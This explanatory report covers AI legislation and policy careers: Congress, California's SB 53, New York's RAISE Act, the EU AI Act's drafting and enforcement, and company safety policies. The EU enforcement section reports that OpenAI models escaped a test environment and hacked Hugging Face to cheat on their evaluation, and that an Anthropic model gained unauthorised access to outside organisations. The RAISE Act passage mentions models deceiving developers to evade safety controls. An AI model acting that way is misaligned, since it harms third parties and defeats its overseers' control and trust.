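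Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so committee approval was not the main obstacle. That same week, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October.

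Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it has to go through committee again, under new chairs. Democrats won both chambers in November and could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026).

The change will move many jobs because, by custom, the majority controls about two thirds of a House committee's staff budget and the minority about one third. Republican committee staff therefore stand to lose roughly half their funding, and Democrats to double theirs. 80,000 Hours advises people whose party is in the minority that a committee job is still good career capital, because the next election may improve their position. Democratic aides who followed that advice are now in line for more senior posts, while Republicans who prepared just as well will compete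 for fewer places.

AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on their first day. He suggested independent testing of models, a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control, and a select committee on AI. Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers, and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Either committee would need specialist staff whom Congress does not yet employ.

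Passing laws will remain difficult. With 56 seats, Democrats would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and Trump could veto whatever they passed. Investigations are easier, since a majority can generally issue subpoenas without the other party's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that Democrats have promised into AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. In 2027, committees may therefore have more use for people who can read internal company documents and question executives than for people who can draft a licensing scheme.

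The next TechCongress fellows start in early January, at about the same time as the new Congress. They will begin interviewing with offices about three weeks later, while the new committee chairs are still hiring.

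## State lawmakers: the New York and California AI safety laws

State legislatures have been passing AI laws while bills in Congress wait for a vote. In 2025 they considered well over 1,000 AI-related bills and enacted more than 100, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Two of those laws, one in California and one in New York, deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, sponsored New York's with state Senator Andrew Gounardes. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, but only Wiener won.

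### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener was a lawyer and a city supervisor before he entered the state Senate in 2016, and he was best known for laws that made it easier to build housing. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. The state attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

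Much of the expertise came from outside the legislature. In California, an organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which means it helps draft the text, finds witnesses and lobbies for votes while a legislator takes the bill through the legislature. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth group.

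MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* mentions the major lobbying campaigns that followed and a short documentary about Wiener's bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker whose district overlapped with Wiener's. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener made several. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

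In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about innovation, and Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) gives this as the reason for the veto.

### How SB 53 passed

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

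Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. It was at first limited to the least disputed parts of SB 1047, protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts had reported, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode and Economic Security Action California were sponsors again, joined by a new group, the Secure AI Project. Shortly before the final votes, Wiener removed a requirement for outside audits, although the governor's experts had favoured outside checks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

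SB 53 doesn't resolve the main objection in Newsom's veto message, because it still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The changes that reduced companies' legal exposure probably mattered more to his decision to sign. Under SB 53, the state cannot block a model's release on the grounds that it is too dangerous, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The expert group also made it easier for Newsom to sign, because he could present the bill as following advice he had commissioned from a group that included a critic of the earlier bill.

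Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and on SB 53 as Encode's general counsel. He influenced both bills without holding public office, but the work exposed him to pressure. In October 2025 he said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was behind Encode's criticism. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

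### What happened to the RAISE Act

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers include the military and the immigration authorities. He joined the Assembly in 2023. When he introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, he asked AI developers in his memo to have a safety plan, get an outsider to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

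SB 1047 was the model for his bill. The New York State Senate's first text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models but set the maximum fines at half of SB 1047's percentages.

| | First text, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | The same | Developers with revenue over $500 million | The same as the amended law |
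| Smaller models trained to copy large ones | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million each |

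The bill lost two of Bores's four demands, the whistleblower protections and the audit, before the legislature voted in June 2025. According to MultiState, Bores explained that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section, but no existing law replaced the audit. On the day the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes said it would ensure that nobody had "an incentive to cut corners or put profits over safety", in a statement published by the New York State Senate. By then the bill relied largely on the release ban and the fines to discourage companies from cutting corners. Governor Kathy Hochul later removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

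Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and she had leverage because a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. She reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or else veto the bill, and Bores negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

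Bores kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. Under the first text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of disaster. Under the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, theft or loss of control of a model is a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers must still report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around safety controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

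The fines also matter less to a large company. The first text allowed a fine of at least $5 million for any developer it covered, and a larger one for developers that spent more on training. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to face the main duties.

The negotiations also added a dedicated state office, funded by fees on the developers, which neither Bores's original bill nor California's law had. It will sit in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and MultiState says these may include additional reporting duties. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years to operate in the state. Registration opened in the autumn of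 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November article in The Paypers. The office's staff could restore some of what Bores gave up or do little more than collect documents. Bores's current Assembly term ends the day before the law takes effect.

One of his lost provisions appears in the frontier safety law that Illinois passed in 2026, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

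### Why states act faster

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine months from introduction to the governor's signature. That somewhat understates how long the laws took, because both bills reused work on SB 1047, which was introduced nearly 20 months before SB 53 was signed. The states still moved quickly compared with Congress, where AI bills have stalled even after clearing committee.

One reason is that Democrats control both legislative chambers and the governor's office in California and New York. The lawmakers who wrote the bills didn't need Republican votes, and no minority could block them with a filibuster. But they did need the governor, who may be the only person a state lawmaker has left to persuade and can demand almost anything in return for signing. In both states, the governor decided how strong the law would be.

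Technical knowledge is also scarcer in state capitols. Few people there can explain how a training threshold works, which gives an advantage to a legislator with a computer science degree or a nonprofit with a finished draft bill. The shortage also helps industry lobbyists, who can supply text to offices that lack the staff to check it.

State laws can also reach well beyond the state. A company that sells the same model everywhere has little reason to write a separate safety framework for each state, so it tends to follow the strictest rule that applies to it. For example, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline. Hochul's insistence on matching California limited how much more New York could require of companies, though it gave them what she called a "unified benchmark".

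This reach creates a legal risk, because American courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. The amended RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and MultiState thinks this limit could help the law survive a challenge on these grounds.

### The campaign against Bores, and for him

In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future's funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and co-founders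 of OpenAI and Palantir.

Leading the Future spent over $7 million against Bores, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), a New Republic article published on the day of the primary. Public First Action, which favours regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic, spent $10 million supporting him. Leading the Future put the total for Bores at $21 million, from five groups it linked to "Anthropic and its allies". Another press tally has $13.1 million for him and $8.1 million against. The totals depend on which groups one counts as linked to AI companies, but in every count more of that money supported Bores than opposed him.

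A strategist working with the Bores campaign told Janssen that the industry wanted to use the race to show members of Congress that trying to regulate it meant "complete political destruction". Leading the Future denied that it opposed regulation and said it wanted a single national framework.

Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 87% of ballots counted, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 40,106 votes (39.1%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%) (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). At that point, about 2,150 voters switching from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result, so even a small influence on voters could have decided the race.

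The attack advertisements may have done so. They focused on Bores's time at Palantir and its work for the immigration authorities, which was a damaging subject in a Manhattan primary. Bores says he left the company over that work. The advertisements drew on the same technical career that had helped him write the bill. But his supporters had more than enough money to reply, and being targeted by the industry also gave him publicity that a two-term Assembly member could not otherwise have expected.

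Lasher's local support is at least as good an explanation. Nadler, who had represented the Upper West Side since 1992, wanted Lasher to succeed him. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three backed him, as did much of the West Side's political establishment. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who represented much of the East Side until 2023, and he built a coalition around being tough on AI companies.

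About a quarter of the vote went to other candidates, including John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump. Either might have taken more votes from Bores than from Lasher, or the reverse. Some voters may also have disliked the AI money supporting Bores as much as the money opposing him. Polls from before and after the advertisements would help separate these explanations. The result alone doesn't show who would have won without the AI spending, so it doesn't prove that the industry can remove lawmakers who regulate it.

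The money could still discourage other legislators. Few of them can count on an outside group to spend $10 million answering attacks on them, and those who want to run for higher office may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. If legislators accept such help, voters may reasonably ask whether they will regulate Anthropic as strictly as its competitors.

### Wiener's election

Wiener announced his campaign for Pelosi's House seat in October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In California, the top two primary candidates advance regardless of party, and Wiener faced a fellow Democrat, city supervisor Connie Chan, in the November 2026 general election. *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Pelosi endorsed Chan. Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener was leading 55.5% to 44.5%, according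 to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026).

Wiener and Bores each ran against the retiring member's preferred candidate, and Wiener won while Bores lost. Their AI laws probably don't explain the difference. California state Senate districts have nearly a million residents, more than US House districts, and Wiener's covered all of San Francisco, so he had already represented most of the voters in his House race for years. New York Assembly districts have about 135,000 residents, roughly a sixth of a House district, so most voters in the 12th had never been able to vote for Bores. Wiener also had a long record on housing, which affects San Franciscans more directly than incident reports from AI companies.

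Writing AI safety legislation probably helped Bores's career more than Wiener's, even though Bores lost. It brought Bores national attention and wealthy supporters. Wiener was already well established, so it was one more achievement for him, and the veto of SB 1047 did him no obvious harm.

### The threat of preemption

Congress or the courts could undo both laws. After Republican leaders' second attempt to preempt state AI laws failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and White House staff to draft a preemption law for Congress. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It could not cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

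According to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, the best-known court fight since then has been over Colorado's AI law, which lawmakers wrote mainly to stop automated systems from discriminating. California's law was still in force in November, and New York was preparing to start enforcing its own.

Congress remains the greater danger to the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption, and Roll Call's report on it named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The two sponsors then spent seven weeks revising their draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed the preemption, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but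 Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Even if Congress preempts the state laws, they could still shape the federal rules. Like the California and New York laws, the FRONTIER Act includes safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would add the outside audits that Wiener and Bores both had to drop. Some of this resemblance comes from industry practice, since leading companies had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, as the RAISE Act notes. For people who want strict rules, trading the state laws for a federal one could be worthwhile if Congress keeps the audits and funds enforcement, but not if the final bill keeps the preemption and weakens everything else.

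Wiener takes his House seat when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then and its sponsors reintroduce it, he may have to vote on whether to override his own law.

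## The EU AI Act: parliamentary staff and Commission officials

The European Union had a binding AI law more than a year before California or New York did. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The EU can fine a developer that neglects those duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fines under both states' laws are far lower. Elected politicians approved the Act, but officials and parliamentary aides wrote and negotiated much of its wording.

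### How the EU writes a law

Normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law, and its civil servants write the first draft. The European Parliament and the Council then amend the draft separately. In the Parliament, which is elected, a member called the rapporteur leads the work on a bill, and the other party groups appoint members to negotiate with the rapporteur. The Council brings together ministers from the 27 national governments, and a different country chairs it every six months. Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they negotiate a single text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

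Politicians lead the trilogues, but their staff meet more often and work through a four-column table. Three columns hold the Commission, Parliament and Council versions, and the fourth is for the compromise. Staff fill in the fourth column wherever they can agree and leave the rest to the politicians. An aide in these meetings has some of the power Dean Ball had when he managed the draft of Trump's Action Plan, but the other two institutions can reject any line.

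### The people who drafted and negotiated it

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting in the Commission. He started working for the EU in 2001, according to IESE, a business school that interviewed him. He left in 2009 for a master's degree in the United States and stayed to work for a development project that brought new technology to poor villages. In 2017 he came back to work on policy for emerging technologies, so he was well placed when the Commission decided to regulate AI.

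In the Parliament, two rapporteurs shared responsibility for the bill. One was Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian. His lead technical negotiator was Laura Caroli, according to Bracy's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*. Caroli has a doctorate in geopolitics and had worked for an Italian parliamentary committee and a think tank in Rome. According to her Tech Policy Press profile, *Laura Caroli*, she worked with Benifei for ten years and also covered consumer protection, foreign affairs and defence.

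Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was the other rapporteur and the only elected politician of the four. He began as a judge and ran legal departments for international missions in Kosovo, according to DES's *Dragos Tudorache*. He then worked for the Commission, partly on the EU's border databases, and served as Romania's interior minister before he entered the European Parliament in 2019.

Kai Zenner became head of office in 2017 for Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who negotiated for the largest party group. Zenner had studied politics and law, and Webit lists an earlier research job at the European office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Voss's party. His slides, *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, list nine laws and other files he has worked on, from privacy to whistleblowing. Unusually for an aide, he ranked 13th in one category of Politico's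 2023 power list, according to Rise of AI's *Kai Zenner*.

None of them trained as a computer scientist. They knew how EU institutions work before AI became a major political subject, so their careers fit 80,000 Hours' advice to enter government early better than Ball's career does. Luck also mattered, because an aide negotiates a law only if the member they work for gets a leading role on it. Most public information about their roles in the Act comes from interviews and speakers' biographies, which tend to present people favorably.

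### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended purpose. It classed software that sorts job applications as high-risk, but not spam filters. A model that can write both poems and computer code has no single intended purpose, and the proposal had no rules for it.

| Date | Text | Duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
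| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Mentioned, but exempt unless someone gives the model a regulated purpose |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk requirements for any model that could have a high-risk use, with details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for all "foundation models", including reducing foreseeable risks and summarising copyrighted training data |
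| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, and extra duties for the most powerful |

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, pointed out that the proposed AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI models. Council officials were the first to add them, a year before the release of ChatGPT, but Slovenia's draft favoured the companies that developed the models by placing no duties on them. In May 2022 French officials, who then chaired the Council, reversed this approach and gave the developers duties. That September, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the burden to fall mainly on the businesses that put models to risky uses.

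The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Parliament was still divided the following March, when Visser (2023) interviewed Tudorache. Progress was slow, and members were still arguing over how to define AI. That month the two rapporteurs' offices circulated wording on general-purpose models, and in May the responsible committees prepared to vote after "long months of internal negotiations" (Agence Europe, *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*). Parliament's version gave foundation models their own duties instead of classing them all as high-risk, so OpenAI got part of what it had asked for.

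Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that foundation models were still one of three main obstacles in late October. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for the most capable models only. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for any foundation model, and Parliament's negotiators cut short a staff-level meeting in protest. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied their governments hard. Mistral's adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022, so in this case a former official's move into industry worked against the parliamentary staff.

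The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and summarise its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models that present "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model presents such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The three governments failed to prevent binding duties, but the codes they wanted became a way for companies to show that they comply.

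Governments thus came close to removing the duties, and aides could not have outvoted them. The staff had more control over definitions, thresholds and lists of documents. No public evidence ties a particular clause to Caroli or Zenner, though DIGITIMES Asia's *From Brussels to the world* credits Zenner with helping to lead the technical agreements.

### Mazzini's objections

Mazzini left the Commission in 2024 and moved to MIT. He quit because he worried about how the Act would work and how it would affect European competitiveness, according to SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025). He told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the Act goes further than necessary in places. He is most critical of the rules for general-purpose models. ECIPE's *Should the EU pause its AI Act* summarises his view that lawmakers panicked over ChatGPT and rushed new sections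 into a nearly finished law. He wanted the EU to halt implementation and write a better law, if it needed one at all.

Mazzini is right that the final two-level scheme took shape within about two months. But the Council had been working on these models since 2021, so ChatGPT did not start the effort. He also has a stake in the original design, which the changes complicated, though giving up a secure job suggests that he is sincere.

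Other critics quickly took up Mazzini's argument. In September 2024 a right-wing French member of the European Parliament submitted a formal question to the Commission, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Androuët, 2024). It presented his doubts alongside figures showing that the EU and Britain together produced only 2% of AI patents from 2010 to 2022.

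In Bird & Bird's *AI Act in progress*, an interview from before the Act was final, Zenner complained that the Act spread responsibility over too many authorities. He warned that a shortage of experts and money could make the whole law fail.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on what counts as compliance. A code of practice provides it. The Commission picked 13 outside experts to chair the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his deputies was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped found Britain's AI taskforce. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies should govern risk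 internally.

Euronews reported in February 2025 that the chairs needed at least an extra month to work in comments from industry. They finished the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and their staff now have to carry out its commitments. Meta refused, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

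This gave experts who aren't EU citizens a chance to write European rules without taking a government job. A few months of part-time work may have affected company practice more than years in a junior post. But such openings are rare, and the Commission mostly chose people who already had a reputation.

### Staffing the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the office in May 2024 and put Lucilla Sioli, an experienced Commission official, in charge. The Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

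Technical specialists usually join as contract agents, who can stay for at most six years. Permanent officials normally have to pass a competition that can take a year or more. Both kinds of job are generally open only to EU citizens, so most American, British and Canadian researchers cannot apply.

Pay is another obstacle. A contract agent in the highest group starts on a basic salary of roughly €48,000 to €72,000 a year. Britain's institute offers researchers more, and frontier AI companies pay far more than either. The gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in salary, because EU staff pay a fairly low EU tax in place of national income tax, and many who move from another country get an extra 16%.

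The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. About half a year before the duties on models began, Voss wrote that the office had some 85 staff, of whom only about 30 were working on the Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. It puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with.

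By June 2026 the office had reached its planned size. More than 40 people worked in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to an official answer cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly later count of 36. Eight think tanks want 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders. By 2030, contract agents who joined in 2024 will have reached the six-year limit.

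These numbers partly support Zenner's warning about experts and money, and show how long the gap lasted. A new regulator's work is most demanding when it is deciding what to ask companies for, and the AI Office spent much of that period hiring.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines.

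Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

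The first hard case had already come in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as the Chinese business news site Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so his complaint may have been about the timing.

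OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the Commission, which judged them insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes each company had made since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, wants strict enforcement.

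*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their models got out. But it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have little power over some of the most dangerous points in a model's development. A few words from the 2023 negotiations could decide whether it applies, which supports the claim that drafting details matter.

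*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss has called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market. The lack of such action is weak evidence of timidity, because four months is a short time for a regulator that must be able to defend its decisions in court.

### What the digital omnibus changed

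On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Negotiators agreed on the AI changes on 7 May 2026. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. The amendments also exempted industrial applications from the high-risk requirements, according to *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*. New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

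The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Mazzini had asked for a halt mainly because of the rules for these models, but the EU instead postponed the high-risk rules that his own team had designed. One practical reason is that the high-risk rules depend partly on national authorities, and many countries were late. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高.

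### Careers in Brussels and Washington

An aide can do more lawmaking in the European Parliament than in Congress. Caroli and Zenner were personal aides who negotiated a law that now applies in 27 countries, while aides in Congress mostly work on bills that never pass. As in Congress, each aide's job depended on one member, but members of the European Parliament serve five-year terms and US representatives serve two-year terms.

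Commission officials also have more job security than their American counterparts. Most are permanent or on fixed contracts, and an election doesn't replace thousands of them. The AI Office has legal powers that the American testing centre lacks. In response to the announcement of the new powers, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator, the role that 80,000 Hours expected the United States to play.

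Washington has advantages that the EU cannot gain by passing laws. The leading AI companies and their executives are American, and the US government controls exports of the chips they use, buys their products and runs the intelligence agencies that track threats to them. It can also act faster, as Ball wrote a national plan in about three months, while the EU took more than five years to get from Mazzini's proposal to enforceable rules on models. People who want to move repeatedly between government, think tanks and companies will also find more openings in Washington.

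Citizenship will decide where many people can work, because security-cleared and permanent US government jobs are largely closed to foreigners, and the AI Office is closed to most non-Europeans. It is easier to use expertise in another country than to qualify for a government job there. After the Act passed, Caroli could no longer negotiate European law, but she became a senior fellow at CSIS in Washington, where she could explain it to Americans.

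## Inside AI companies: safety policies and policy teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

Policy staff at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly either write and apply the company's safety framework or represent the company to governments. For example, when the EU's AI Office asks a developer how it prevents the theft of its models, one employee writes the answer, but someone else at the company probably decided months earlier how much protection to pay for.

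### Where each job gets its power

Staff who work on safety frameworks decide which abilities would make a model dangerous, arrange tests for them and advise on whether the safeguards are good enough. They have the most power when a model cannot be released without their assessment, because executives then have to wait for it. A published commitment also helps them because breaking it in public is embarrassing, although the executives they are supposed to restrain can usually rewrite it.

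Government relations staff draft proposals, brief officials and negotiate when something goes wrong, but they rarely make decisions about models. To have influence, they need access to both the chief executive and officials. An official has little reason to bargain with a lobbyist who can't get the company to change its behaviour.

The board is above both groups. 80,000 Hours suggests that a seat on the board of a frontier AI company could be very influential. But events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a board also needs the support of the staff and investors the company depends on. Helen Toner, a director who worked at CSET, and three other directors used their legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner then left the board.

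### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came partly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the idea, then joined Anthropic in 2025 and helped rewrite the policy in 2026.

The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. After a year, Anthropic (2026) admitted several small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests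 from three months to six.

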